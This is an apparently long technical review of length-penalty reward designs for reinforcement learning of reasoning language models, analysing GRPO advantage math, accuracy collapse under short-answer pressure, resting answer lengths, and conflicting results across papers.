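The wrong-answer term in the main series has the opposite effect from the one in the paper's explanation. As printed, the term is −β for an empty answer and 0 for an answer at the token limit, so it penalizes short wrong answers most. The explanation assumes a reward of −β·L, which penalizes long ones. For the group of three wrong answers from the earlier sections, the GRPO advantages are:

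| Wrong answer | Reward as printed | Reward in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −1.02 | +1.02 |
| 3,000 tokens | −0.34 | +0.34 |
| 8,000 tokens | +1.36 | −1.36 |

If the code matched the printed formula, all-wrong groups pushed answers to become longer, and something else caused the collapse. But the sign in the formula may be a misprint. The paper's equation for ACOER also seems to contain an error, because it adds the formatting point only to wrong answers, which would give them almost the same reward as correct ones.

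The timing of the collapses fits the printed version better, though. Accuracy broke down by step 600 with β = 0.01, by step 800 with 0.05 and by step 1,000 with 0.10. Lee and colleagues expect a larger β to speed up shortening, but in their runs the collapse came latest with the largest β, as it would if short wrong answers were penalized. With only one run at each weight, this order would occur by chance one time in six.

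Two of the other three runs in the collapsing group don't penalize long wrong answers either. One uses a reward based on GRPO-LEAD, a method unrelated to LEAD. It gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, which makes it a correct-only design, and it fell to 55.8% with 1,005 tokens. Its length penalty for correct answers also differs from the published one. *GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025) multiplies a correct answer's reward by e^(−0.05z), where z is its distance from the mean correct length in standard deviations, so an answer one standard deviation longer than the mean loses about 5%. Lee and colleagues used e^(−L/L_max), which removes almost two-thirds of the reward at the token limit.

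Another run, based on ReCut, uses a reward of 1/length for a correct answer and −1/length for a wrong one. Here too, the shortest wrong answer gets the largest penalty.

The plain linear penalty, r = c − 0.3·L/L_max, is the only listed reward that clearly penalizes long wrong answers. The run that used it collapsed, going from 86.8% with 3,279 tokens at step 400 to 68.0% with 561 tokens at step 1,200. But this reward penalizes correct answers at the same rate per token as the β = 0 runs did, and one of those runs ended at 59.6% with 591 tokens. We therefore can't tell whether penalizing the wrong answers made any difference.

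### Pressure from correct answers

Every run in the main series gave a bonus to short correct answers, and that bonus may be enough to explain the collapses. Four of the five runs collapsed, including the second β = 0 run, which followed nearly the same path as the β = 0.01 run. If the wrong-answer term had no effect, the one run that didn't collapse would still be one of the two β = 0 runs 40% of the time.

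The run that did not collapse had still degraded more than its MATH-500 score indicates. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 harder competition problems, fell from 55.3% to 33.2% by step 1,200, close to the collapsed linear run's 32.5%. A run without any length term kept its accuracy on both tests, so length pressure of some kind probably caused the drop.

Most of that pressure probably came from all-correct groups, where the weight of 0.3 cancels. The same model produced far more all-correct groups than all-wrong ones in the MATH-500 samples from He and colleagues. Dai and colleagues also saw reasoning length collapse quickly when the training questions were too easy, which fits this account.

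### Why the pressure persists

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to advantages that grow without limit. When all the answers in a group are wrong and their lengths converge, the standard deviation of the rewards approaches zero, and they argue that dividing by it makes the advantages explode. That is incorrect. With two wrong answers, the mean reward lies halfway between them and the standard deviation is half the gap, so

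A = ±(|r₁ − r₂|/2) / (|r₁ − r₂|/2) = ±1

The paper derives this value but then wrongly says that it diverges, because it lets the standard deviation shrink while holding the gap fixed, when the two shrink together. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9, however similar the answers are. If the rewards become almost identical, the ε in the denominator reduces the advantages to zero.

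What grows is the advantage per token of difference. Two wrong answers always differ in advantage by 2. That comes to 0.002 per token if their lengths are 1,000 tokens apart and 0.2 per token if they are 10 apart. The pressure doesn't explode, but it weakens too slowly. As a rough guide, a training step changes the average length in proportion to the covariance between advantage and length. For an all-wrong group under a linear penalty with weight w, the covariance is

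- −std(L) with GRPO's division
- −w·std(L)² without it

If the spread of lengths falls from 1,000 tokens to 100, the push toward shorter answers becomes ten times weaker with the division and a hundred times weaker without it. The same calculation applies to all-correct groups.

The training logs show no sign of exploding updates either. Groups with identical rewards produce no update, and in collapsing runs the share of these groups rose above half about 200 steps before accuracy fell. In stable runs it stayed below 35%. This share could still be a useful early warning.

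A threshold penalty is safer because the length term stops distinguishing between answers once they are all below the threshold. Lee and colleagues also argue that it is safe because its slope is zero almost everywhere, but GRPO compares reward values and never uses the slope. A wrong answer just under the threshold therefore still gets a higher reward than a wrong answer just over it.

### How a run can collapse

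A length penalty can cause collapse even without exploding advantages. If it favors the shortest answer in all-wrong groups, the model's attempts at hard questions become shorter and succeed less often, which creates more all-wrong groups and more pressure to shorten answers. With 16 answers per group, a model that solves a question 20% of the time gets all of them wrong in 2.8% of groups. That share rises to 19% at a solve rate of 10%, and to 44% at 5%. Yi and colleagues provide the best evidence for this feedback loop. Changing ShorterBetter's target in all-wrong groups from the mean length to the shortest was enough to make training collapse.

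The pressure to shorten answers in all-correct groups is partly self-limiting. When shorter answers start to fail, some of these groups become mixed, and correctness then affects the advantages much more than length does. But training can reinforce longer reasoning only if the model still produces it. By the time accuracy drops, long attempts may be so rare that they seldom appear in a group, while the shortest correct answers still earn more reward than slightly longer ones. This last part is conjecture, but it would explain how a correct-only run can collapse and why it doesn't recover.

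Favoring the shortest wrong answer therefore seems to be enough to cause a collapse, but runs can also collapse without it.

### ACOER's remedy

ACOER gives wrong answers no length term and tries to control the pressure on correct ones. It compares each answer's length with a budget B, set at 85% of the running average length of correct answers and never below 512 tokens. A correct answer earns

1 + α·log(6 − 5L/B) / log 6

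The weight α starts at 0.02. It rises by 2% per update while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% per update if accuracy has dropped by more than two points over the last 100 steps. It stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

Lee and colleagues report these results after 1,200 steps, except that the run without a length term is shown at step 1,000:

| Training | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
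| None | 88.8%, 5,553 | 76.4%, 7,958 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 55.3%, 9,579 |
| No length term | 88.8%, 4,091 | 77.6%, 6,277 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 56.2%, 7,982 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4%, 2,255 | 70.9%, 4,149 | 10.0%, 8,191 | 33.2%, 4,767 |
| Linear penalty | 68.0%, 561 | 40.2%, 965 | 0.0%, 1,810 | 32.5%, 1,222 |
| ACOER | 88.4%, 2,134 | 78.1%, 3,509 | 36.7%, 8,922 | 55.3%, 5,177 |

ACOER shortened answers on MATH-500 by 62% and kept nearly all of the accuracy. The main loss was on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, where accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. But this is one run of one small model, and the result may be due to chance, since a fixed correct-only bonus also avoided collapse on MATH-500 in one of two runs.

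It is also unclear why the method would work. The weight α cancels in all-correct groups, so lowering it reduces the length pressure only in mixed groups. The budget may matter more than α. As printed, the logarithm is undefined for answers more than 2% longer than the running average, so the code must handle them differently. If it gives no bonus to any answer over budget, the length term would not affect questions that always need longer answers than average. That would fit the savings, which were 79% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 53% on the hardest.

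### Evidence from other teams

Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a linear length penalty on every answer, starting at 0.001 per token. When the weight was fixed, length and accuracy both dropped sharply at around step 100. At 0.001 per token, the reward itself can explain the collapse, because 1,000 extra tokens lower the reward as much as a wrong answer does. In the six-answer group, the 1,000-token wrong answer would tie with the shortest correct answer and score higher than the other two correct ones.

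They then let the weight follow accuracy:

new weight = max(0, old weight + 0.001·(accuracy − 0.62))

The 0.62 was the model's accuracy on the first training batch. This version stayed stable through the end of training at step 420. Average length on the training questions fell from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000. On the test sets, wrong and correct answers both shrank by more than 55%, and accuracy fell by less than four points.

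But the weight had reached zero by about step 100 and stayed near it, so most of the run had almost no length term. The experiment suggests a penalty on wrong answers can be harmless if it ends in time. When Su and Cardie made the weight adjust ten times more slowly, it stayed too high for too long and the run collapsed. Reaching exactly zero probably matters too, since GRPO would restore even a tiny weight to full strength in uniform groups.

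Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, saw a different failure. Their method, JET, cuts some of the model's answers short, makes it give a final answer from that point, and trains on the full and shortened versions together. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and tested it on five mathematics sets:

| Length reward | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
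|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| Correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| All answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |
| None | 62.4% | 3,974 |

Extending the length reward to wrong answers almost eliminated the reduction in length, but the run didn't collapse. Han and colleagues explain that short wrong answers and long correct ones earned similar rewards, which weakened the incentive to shorten correct answers. With their settings, the shortest wrong answer could earn 1.19 for brevity, more than the 0.95 that the longest correct answer would earn for accuracy and length combined.

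That ranking should have favored short wrong answers, but the model kept writing long ones. Two correct-only runs also ended with long answers, one at 4,547 tokens with the accuracy weight raised to 1.5 and the other at 4,482 with the length weight raised to 1.5. The method seems sensitive to its weights in general, so the ablation is weak evidence about the gate and even weaker evidence about collapse.

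Li and colleagues give no figures for their collapsed run with Kimi's term. A correct-only penalty also did badly on MATH-500 in the same experiments, so restricting Kimi's term to correct answers might not have prevented the collapse. Chen and colleagues also had trouble with the term, as did Yuan and colleagues.

Li and colleagues' test of simple additive penalties is more informative. Without a gate, answers quickly got shorter and the task reward fell at every weight they tried, as expected if GRPO cancels the weight. Their multiplicative reward kept improving.

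*Step-GRPO* (2026) reports a milder decline. A fixed token penalty lowered validation accuracy from about 82% to 74% as answers shortened. A penalty based on comparisons within the group kept accuracy near 82% while cutting reasoning from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000. The results can therefore depend on how a design measures length as well as which answers it penalizes.

Several stable designs, including Apriel-Reasoner, *ERR+* and ShorterBetter, penalize long wrong answers but don't reward the shortest ones for being shortest.

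Zhang and colleagues' linear penalty has no such protection, and its penalty per token was only a third lower than in Lee and colleagues' linear run. Training duration may explain the different outcomes. At step 400, all five runs in Lee and colleagues' main series still scored between 86.8% and 88.6%, so an experiment that ended there would have missed every collapse. ShorterBetter trained for only 200 to 300 steps, although the number of questions in a step varies between papers.

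### An experiment that would settle it

The decisive experiment would compare a reward with no length term to rewards with a penalty that rises with length on correct answers only, wrong answers only, or both. Lee and colleagues tested close equivalents of three of these four rewards, but none of their listed rewards penalizes only wrong answers for length.

Each version would need about ten runs with different random seeds. If all ten runs collapsed in one version and five in another, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Lee and colleagues needed 48 GPU-hours per run, so 40 runs would take 1,920 GPU-hours, less than four times what they used for their 11 configurations.

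If the runs that penalize length only in wrong answers collapsed, repeating them without the groups in which every answer is wrong would show whether those groups caused the collapse. If the original runs stayed stable, the length penalty on correct answers would be the most likely cause of collapse, and limiting the penalty to correct answers would do little to prevent it.

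## At what length each design comes to rest

The simple model below is meant only to put the main designs on the same scale. It does not come from any of the papers on length terms, which share no formula for the resting length.

For a single question, let p be the chance that an answer of L tokens is correct, and p′ the amount by which one more token raises that chance. Answer length comes to rest where one more token no longer changes the average reward. The calculation holds the group's statistics, such as its solve rate and mean length, fixed, because one answer among 16 barely changes them. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so it describes RLOO better than GRPO.

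### Fixed charges per token

Under an ungated charge of k per token, the average reward is p − kL, and answers rest where

p′ = k

With a correct-only gate, the average reward is p(1 − kL). An extra token now costs k only when the answer is correct, so the condition becomes

p′(1 − kL) = kp

Dividing both sides by p gives p′/p on the left, which is the relative gain in the solve rate. With a gated penalty, this relative gain must offset the penalty for an extra token, whereas with an ungated penalty the gain in percentage points must do so. Under a gate, a token that raises the solve rate from 5% to 5.01% therefore counts as much as one that raises it from 50% to 50.1%.

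Now suppose the charge applies to every answer but is proportional to the solve rate, as in ALP above its floor. The condition is

p′ = kp

This differs from the gated condition only by the factor 1 − kL, which is close to 1 unless answers are very long. A gate therefore already scales the pressure to difficulty almost exactly as ALP does. If a designer adds such a rule to a gated charge, the solve rate enters twice:

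p′(1 − kpL) = kp²

The pressure now grows roughly with the square of the solve rate, so a question the model solves 10% of the time gets about 1% of the pressure of one it always solves.

### Charges relative to the group

For an answer of average length, each extra token lowers GR³'s factor, 1/(1 + α·L/L̄), by a proportion α/((1 + α)L), so answers rest where

Lp′/p = α/(1 + α)

The left side is the percentage by which the solve rate rises when answers get 1% longer. At α = 0.33, answer length settles where 1% more tokens would raise the solve rate by about 0.25%.

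Arora and Zanette's penalty takes α/2 off the reward of a correct answer of average length and another α/(4s) for each extra token, where s is the standard deviation of the lengths. That gives

p′/p = α/(4s(1 − α/2))

As s shrinks, answers rest at a shorter length.

### A worked example

Suppose accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off:

p = m(1 − e^(−L/t))

Here m is the highest solve rate the model can reach, and t sets how many tokens it needs. An answer of t tokens reaches 63% of the maximum, and one of 3t tokens reaches 95%. Take an easy question with m = 0.98 and t = 500, a hard one with m = 0.4 and t = 6,000, and a very hard one with m = 0.1 and t = 6,000. The charge k is 0.00002, so 5,000 tokens cost a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. Each cell gives the resting length in tokens and the solve rate there:

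| Design | Easy | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 2,290, 97% | 7,220, 28% | 0, 0% |
| Gated | 2,280, 97% | 11,960, 35% | 11,960, 9% |
| Ungated, scaled by solve rate | 2,310, 97% | 13,400, 36% | 13,400, 9% |
| Gated and scaled | 2,300, 97% | 17,960, 38% | 26,370, 10% |
| GR³, α = 0.33 | 1,170, 89% | 14,090, 36% | 14,090, 9% |

On the easy question, the four fixed length penalties lead to final response lengths within 30 tokens of each other, because multiplying a penalty by a solve rate near 1 barely changes it. On the hard question, the longest final length is two and a half times the shortest.

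The zero in the first row means the model does no reasoning on the very hard question. The first token would raise the chance of success by 0.0000167, less than the 0.00002 penalty per token, and every later token would raise it by less. A correctness gate prevents this because the expected penalty falls along with the solve rate. The hard and very hard questions rest at the same length in three of the rows because p′/p doesn't depend on m.

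The weight k affects length much more on hard questions. Doubling it shortens ungated answers by 350 tokens on the easy question and by 4,160 on the hard one. At a little over three times the original k, the model would stop attempting the hard question too.

GR³'s formula has no fixed penalty per token, so it always settles at the same multiple of t, about 2.35, where the solve rate is 90% of its maximum. On the easy question this is half the length that the fixed penalties allow, and accuracy is eight points lower. The average reward would be higher if every answer doubled to 2,340 tokens, because the length factor would stay at 0.75 and the solve rate would rise to 97%. But if only one answer gets longer, it loses reward relative to its group, so training doesn't lengthen the answers. Ning and colleagues' centred penalty had the same weakness.

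### When the spread shrinks with the answers

Arora and Zanette's formula depends on s, the spread in answer length, which usually shrinks as a model's answers get shorter. If s stays at a quarter of the average length, answers to the easy question settle at about 1,250 tokens with α = 0.2, and the solve rate is 90%. If s falls to a tenth of the average, the resting length drops to 540 tokens and the solve rate to 65%.

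Below a spread of about 5.6%, there is no resting length. For length to settle, 1% more tokens would have to raise the solve rate by more than 1%, which can't happen on a curve that starts at zero and only flattens. GR³ avoids this problem because α/(1 + α) is always below 1. The calculation therefore supports Li and colleagues' argument against dividing by the spread, even without GRPO's own division. Answers in Arora and Zanette's experiments didn't shrink to nothing, but training lasted only about 100 steps.

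A sharper comparison is riskier still. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes a one-person project that trained Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model. In its reasoning stage, a correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group, and 0.5 if it was longer. If lengths follow a bell curve, this reward puts about five times as much pressure on an average answer as Arora and Zanette's penalty does at α = 0.2. By the same calculation, lengths come to rest only if their spread exceeds 27% of the average. However short the answers get, nearly half of the correct ones are still longer than the median and earn only 0.5.

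### Why easy answers shrink until errors return

Only groups with both correct and incorrect answers push length up, and on an easy question these become common only once the model starts to fail. With 16 answers per group, 85% of groups are all correct at a solve rate of 99%, 61% at 97%, 19% at 90% and 3% at 80%.

Under RLOO, a small k keeps the pressure from all-correct groups gentle, and a few mixed groups are enough to balance it. That is why the easy question in the table rests at 97%. GRPO's division restores the pressure to full strength. With a very small length weight, the two pushes then balance roughly where

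s·p′·σ̄/(p(1 − p)) = pᴳ

The left side is the upward push from mixed groups, where σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the right-or-wrong rewards. The right side is the share of groups in which all G answers are correct. With 16 answers per group and a spread in length of a quarter of the average, answers to the easy question settle near 1,200 tokens with a solve rate of 89%. That is about half their length under RLOO. The weight k doesn't appear in the equation, so making it smaller doesn't bring the length back.

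If the length term is also ungated, all-wrong groups add their share, (1 − p)ᴳ, to the right side. The outcome on the hard question then depends on how long answers were before training. Answers that start above about 2,800 tokens grow until the length term in mixed groups stops them, while shorter ones shrink toward zero length. On the very hard question, answers shrink from any starting length.

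GR³, dynamic sampling and the method of Hu and colleagues all remove the pressure from all-correct groups.

Vollmer's run had no such safeguard. Between steps 40 and 78, the median answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, shrank from 1,122 tokens to 676, and accuracy fell from 43.9% to 34.3%. On a February 2026 mathematics contest, accuracy fell from 42.4% at step 50 to 24.2% at step 78. Vollmer attributes the decline to the length reward and proves that, under this rule, every correct answer longer than the median gets a negative advantage once more than two-thirds of the group is correct. However, a limit on answer length was also tightening during the run and had reached 1,240 tokens by step 78, so the reward may not be the only cause.

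A shorter correct answer gets 0.5 more reward than a longer one at any solve rate, so training favors the shorter one even when the solve rate is below two-thirds. Above two-thirds, training also makes the longer answer less likely than it was before.

Vollmer's fix is to raise every negative advantage on a correct answer to zero. In an all-correct group, the shorter half of the answers would keep their positive advantage and the longer half would get zero. Longer answers would still become rarer, as under DRPO. The fix would halve the original pressure, so answers would shorten more slowly but would not settle at any length. Vollmer used it in later stages with other training data but never reran the reasoning stage with it.

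### Targets and caps

L1, which penalizes distance from a requested length, has the most predictable resting length. At its penalty weight of 0.0003 per token, answers to the easy question rest at the requested length for any request above about 940 tokens. For shorter requests, answers run over because the extra tokens raise accuracy by more than the penalty. On the hard question, no token raises accuracy by as much as 0.0003, so answers rest at the requested length whatever it is.

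Under a hard cap, if a model could control the length of its answers exactly, their length would drift up to the cap on every question, though very slowly on easy ones. In the example, going from 2,290 to 4,000 tokens gains only one percentage point.

Real answers vary in length, though, and those longer than the cap get no reward, so the average has to stay some way below the cap. If lengths follow a bell curve with a spread of a quarter of the average, a cap of 4,000 tokens gives an average of about 2,500 tokens on the easy question and 2,950 on the two hard ones. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found that training under a 4,096-token limit shortened answers even without a length penalty.

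The *DLER* runs are a good test because their only length term was a 4,000-token cap. Answers levelled off near 2,000 tokens without dynamic sampling, but later grew toward the cap with it. Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to all-correct groups, but such groups can have little direct effect under a hard cap.

The variation in length can explain most of the gap between the plateau and the cap, and the mix of questions may explain the rest. The plotted length is an average over the training batch, so removing the all-correct groups, which had much shorter answers, would raise the average even if no answer changed. The finished model's test results are consistent with this. Allowed up to 32,000 tokens, it averaged 3,230 on AIME 2024, 2,512 on AMC and 1,634 on MATH, so its answers to easy questions were still far below the cap after training with the filter.

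All-correct groups could still have an effect through *DLER*'s normalization across the batch, which also subtracts the batch's mean advantage. If the software takes that mean over tokens instead of answers, long failures pull it below zero, and every answer in an all-correct group gets the same small positive advantage. The loss then spreads each answer's advantage over its tokens, which favors shorter answers. *DLER* doesn't discuss this possibility. Comparing the length of answers to a fixed set of questions in both runs would help to settle how much of the rise was real.

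### GR³'s sweep

The best numerical test of the formulas comes from Li and colleagues, who trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with five values of α. The example curve predicts how the resting length should change with α, whatever m and t are. In the table, each test column gives average tokens, followed by the length relative to the run at α = 0.33:

| α | Predicted relative length | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
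|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 848, 0.38 | 1,754, 0.42 | 6,316, 0.75 | 5,927, 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1,705, 0.77 | 3,245, 0.78 | 7,923, 0.95 | 7,399, 0.91 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 2,214, 1 | 4,153, 1 | 8,381, 1 | 8,137, 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 2,838, 1.28 | 4,887, 1.18 | 10,174, 1.21 | 10,250, 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3,419, 1.54 | 6,235, 1.50 | 10,759, 1.28 | 10,701, 1.32 |

For α from 0.1 to 0.5, the predicted answer lengths on MATH-500 and AMC are within about 6% of the actual lengths, a close fit for such a crude curve. At α = 1, answers on both tests were much shorter than predicted.

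The AIME lengths responded less than the formula predicts. One likely reason is the 16,384-token limit during training. The original model averaged 16,531 tokens on AIME 2024 with a higher limit, so the training limit alone would have shortened its answers to questions of that difficulty at any α. The limit may also have kept the runs with the lightest penalty from settling at a greater length.

Accuracy fits the curve less well. Under the curve, lowering α from 0.33 to 0.1 should raise the solve rate by about 8% in relative terms, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 89.3% to 88.2%. The extra tokens seem to have helped less than the curve implies.

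### Length without a length term

If k is zero, the formulas give p′ = 0, so answers should grow until extra tokens stop helping. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, derive a more direct condition for GRPO. They add up each answer's advantage times its length, which measures the net push on length in a group:

A₁L₁ + … + A_GL_G = G·σ·(L_correct − L_wrong)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong rewards, and the two lengths are the average lengths of the correct and the wrong answers. GRPO therefore lengthens answers only when the correct ones are longer on average than the wrong ones. In the experiments, answers did get longer during training.

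In the six-answer group from the earlier sections, correct and wrong answers both average 4,000 tokens, so the group is at the balance point, with no net push on length. If the longest wrong answer looped until it reached 16,000 tokens, the net push would become negative, and training would shorten answers even without a length term.

The result assumes a loss that weights every token equally, like the one Han, Wang and colleagues used. The original GRPO loss averages within each answer first, so the condition becomes a comparison of harmonic mean lengths, which depend mostly on the shortest answers. In the six-answer group, the harmonic means are about 3,270 tokens for the correct answers and 2,060 for the wrong ones, so the original loss would lengthen the answers.

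Training without a length term can therefore lengthen or shorten answers. Li and colleagues' plain GRPO run lengthened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 answers from 5,399 tokens to 7,138 but shortened its AIME 2024 answers from 16,531 to 13,054. The length limit in training probably explains the drop on AIME, since it made the longest attempts fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* reports that plain GRPO on audio questions shortened answers almost to nothing. If the condition holds there, short answers must have been right at least as often as long ones.

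CLIFF's method uses a stronger model to find the first mistake in a wrong answer and penalizes only what follows. Answers averaged 1,506 tokens with this method and 1,279 with GRPO. When the method also rewarded the part before the mistake as much as a correct answer, the average rose to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell.

### What the formulas leave out

The smooth curve for p is the most doubtful assumption. *Implicit Compression Regularization (2026)* supports a rising curve, since accuracy on hard mathematics kept improving as the allowed length increased. But He and colleagues found that accuracy on moderately difficult questions peaked near the average length of the correct answers. In that case, answers would have a resting length even without a length term. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard (2025)* describes a threshold below which a model's accuracy drops abruptly. With such a threshold,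 most designs would rest just above it, and a slightly heavier penalty could reduce accuracy sharply rather than slightly.

The formulas also treat length as a choice that affects accuracy, but often an answer is long because the attempt is failing. Training that makes endless loops rarer lowers the average length without shortening any successful reasoning.

Response lengths on different questions also don't settle independently, because all the questions share one model. A habit of brevity learned on easy questions can carry over to hard ones, and the size of each group's update determines which questions have the most influence. *ExpThink (2026)* divides advantages by the number of correct answers, which gives hard questions more weight. According to the paper, dividing by the standard deviation instead removed both the signal to be brief on easy questions and the extra push to be correct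 on hard ones. The formulas can't capture this effect, because in them a group's resting length doesn't change when all its advantages are multiplied by the same number.

The choice of algorithm also affects length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds that GSPO's clipping makes correct answers dominate each update, and that per-answer averaging then steadily reduces their length.

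Some designs never settle at a fixed length because the length reward keeps changing. *Not All Tokens Matter* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) first rewards wrong answers for containing more of the tokens that matter to the reasoning. Once accuracy stops improving, it penalizes those tokens instead, and the penalty grows with every further step. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) compares each correct answer with the shortest correct answer the model has ever given to that question. This target can only get shorter, but the penalty applies only while accuracy on the question is above its historical level, which gives the model a chance to recover.

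One result contradicts the predicted order of the designs. In the JET experiments, Han and colleagues got much longer answers when they penalized every answer than when they penalized only correct ones. Under the formulas, a gated design can come to rest at a shorter length than an ungated one only on questions the model nearly always solves, and then only by a few tokens.

Many runs end before answer length settles. In the correct-only run that avoided collapse in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, answers were still getting shorter when training stopped.

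## What the comparisons show about accuracy

Final scores aren't enough to rank designs whose answers end up at different lengths. The design with the heavier penalty will usually produce shorter answers and score lower on accuracy, whatever its formula. Comparing the designs' accuracy at the same answer length is fairer.

### A controlled comparison

The best evidence comes from *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, in which Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota tested several designs in the same training set-up. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty, ALP and DRPO, each at several strengths. They tested only ALP on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, and also trained every model without a length term. Runs for the same model and subject had the same number of steps, and answers were limited to about 16,000 tokens.

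In most cases accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best ALP run of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the run without a length term scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on all four mathematics tests and on programming problems.

The gap on AIME is unlikely to be sampling noise, because with 64 answers to each of the 30 questions, its standard error is at most about 1.3 points. But 24.7% is the best result from several settings, and accuracy might vary more between training runs than between repeated samples from one model.

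There were exceptions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the run without a length term matched or slightly beat the best ALP run, so the penalty saved tokens without improving accuracy. On AIME 2025, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger. Nohara and colleagues suggest that accuracy peaks beyond the lengths they tried because AIME 2025 is harder. This is plausible, but the larger model's best scores on the two contests differ by only about three points. Each contest has 30 questions, so results on a few of them could also produce the opposite trends.

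Tests ruled out two simple explanations for the peak. Heavily penalized runs process fewer tokens per step, so they might have learned less. But they still did worse when every run got the same computing time, which gave the heavily penalized runs more steps. At the other end, long answers might have hit the 32,000-token test limit. Doubling the limit left the pattern unchanged, and most answers that ran past 32,000 tokens also ran past 64,000, so more room wouldn't have helped. Answers that never end could still account for part of the decline.

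On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the three length-reward designs gave similar accuracy at a given response length. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' conclusion from the *DLER* experiments that the optimization matters more than the penalty.

However, the training set-up may have removed the cases in which the designs differ most. It used *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling. If that filtered groups by correctness alone, it dropped the all-wrong groups, where ALP can favor the shortest wrong answer, and the all-correct groups, where GRPO cancels the weight. The penalty strengths suggest that it filtered this way, since the ALP runs went up to β = 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the value Xiang and colleagues used. Such a large weight makes sense if only mixed groups remain, because 4,000 extra tokens then lower the reward by 0.2 when half the answers are correct. The result is therefore good evidence that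 these designs perform alike once uniform groups are removed, but little evidence about an ungated term without that filter.

A fourth method, GFPO (Group Filtered Policy Optimization), didn't shorten answers. It samples a large group of answers and trains only on some of them, such as the shortest, with no length term in the reward. When Nohara and colleagues kept the shortest 8 of 16, answers grew longer than in training with no length control. The method seemed to work at first because their software logged the average length after discarding the long answers. They suspect that the filter also discards long wrong answers, which the model then never learns to avoid. They tried only the simplest version, so other settings might still shorten answers.

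### When users take a majority vote

The best length may be greater for users who sample several answers to a question and keep the most common one than for users who take a single answer.

Nohara and colleagues measured *mode accuracy*, the share of questions on which a model's most common answer is correct. In most settings it kept improving with response length even after the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen. They also measured *mode leakage*, the average share of answers that differ from the most common one. Leakage was often high for models with very short responses, fell near the peak in accuracy, and rose again at greater lengths. Compared with models near the peak, those with longer responses therefore had a correct most common answer on more questions but gave that answer less often.

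A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the most common answer of a model that writes short answers is correct on 60% of questions. It gives the correct answer 95% of the time on those questions and 5% of the time on the rest. A model that writes longer answers has the right most common answer on 66% of questions, but it gives the correct answer only 80% of the time on those and 10% on the rest. If a vote counts as correct when more than half the answers are correct, the results are:

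| Answers per question | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 59.9% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Very many | 60.0% | 66.0% |

The first model can't catch up by using its saved tokens for extra votes, because voting doesn't help on questions where its most common answer is wrong. So a developer who expects users to take one answer should choose the penalty that maximizes single-answer accuracy, while one who expects users to vote over many answers should choose a lighter penalty. With only a few votes, the extra length may not be worthwhile. Nohara and colleagues measured mode accuracy with 16 or 64 answers per question, far more than most users would pay for.

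Voting also requires answers that a program can match. Numbers are easy to match. For code, the researchers grouped programs by their outputs on a set of test inputs, but there is no obvious way to match essays.

It is less clear that length itself causes the scatter. A stronger penalty could make a model's answers more uniform as well as shorter, and comparing finished models can't separate the two effects.

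### One method, very different results

Papers that introduce a new method usually compare it with older ones in a table. Arora and Zanette's penalty appears in many of these tables, and its results vary enormously. Two teams tested it with the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens:

| Tested by | Before training | No length term | With the penalty |
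|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, weight 0.01 | 83.9%, 5,399 | 87.2%, 5,788 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
| Li and colleagues, weight 0.2 | 83.9%, 5,399 | 87.2%, 5,788 | 60.5%, 1,265 |
| Peng and colleagues | 85.0%, 4,662 | 86.1%, 4,166 | 85.5%, 4,209 |

(Peng and colleagues, who developed DDCA, call the method TLMRE, the initials of Arora and Zanette's title, though their citation points to Su and Cardie.)

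Arora and Zanette's penalty badly damages the model in the GR³ comparison by Li and colleagues. In the DDCA comparison, it has almost no effect, and answers are slightly longer than in training without a length term. Peng and colleagues started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a version of the same model that had already been through reinforcement learning. There, the penalty cut GSM8K answers from 1,424 tokens to 785, and accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.4%. Arora and Zanette reported that light penalties shortened answers moderately with small losses in accuracy.

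The teams ran different experiments under the same name, so their results don't contradict each other. Li and colleagues trained for 800 steps and divided by the standard deviation, while Arora and Zanette trained for about 100 steps without that division. Peng and colleagues used a small training set and limited answers to 8,192 tokens, half the limit in the GR³ runs.

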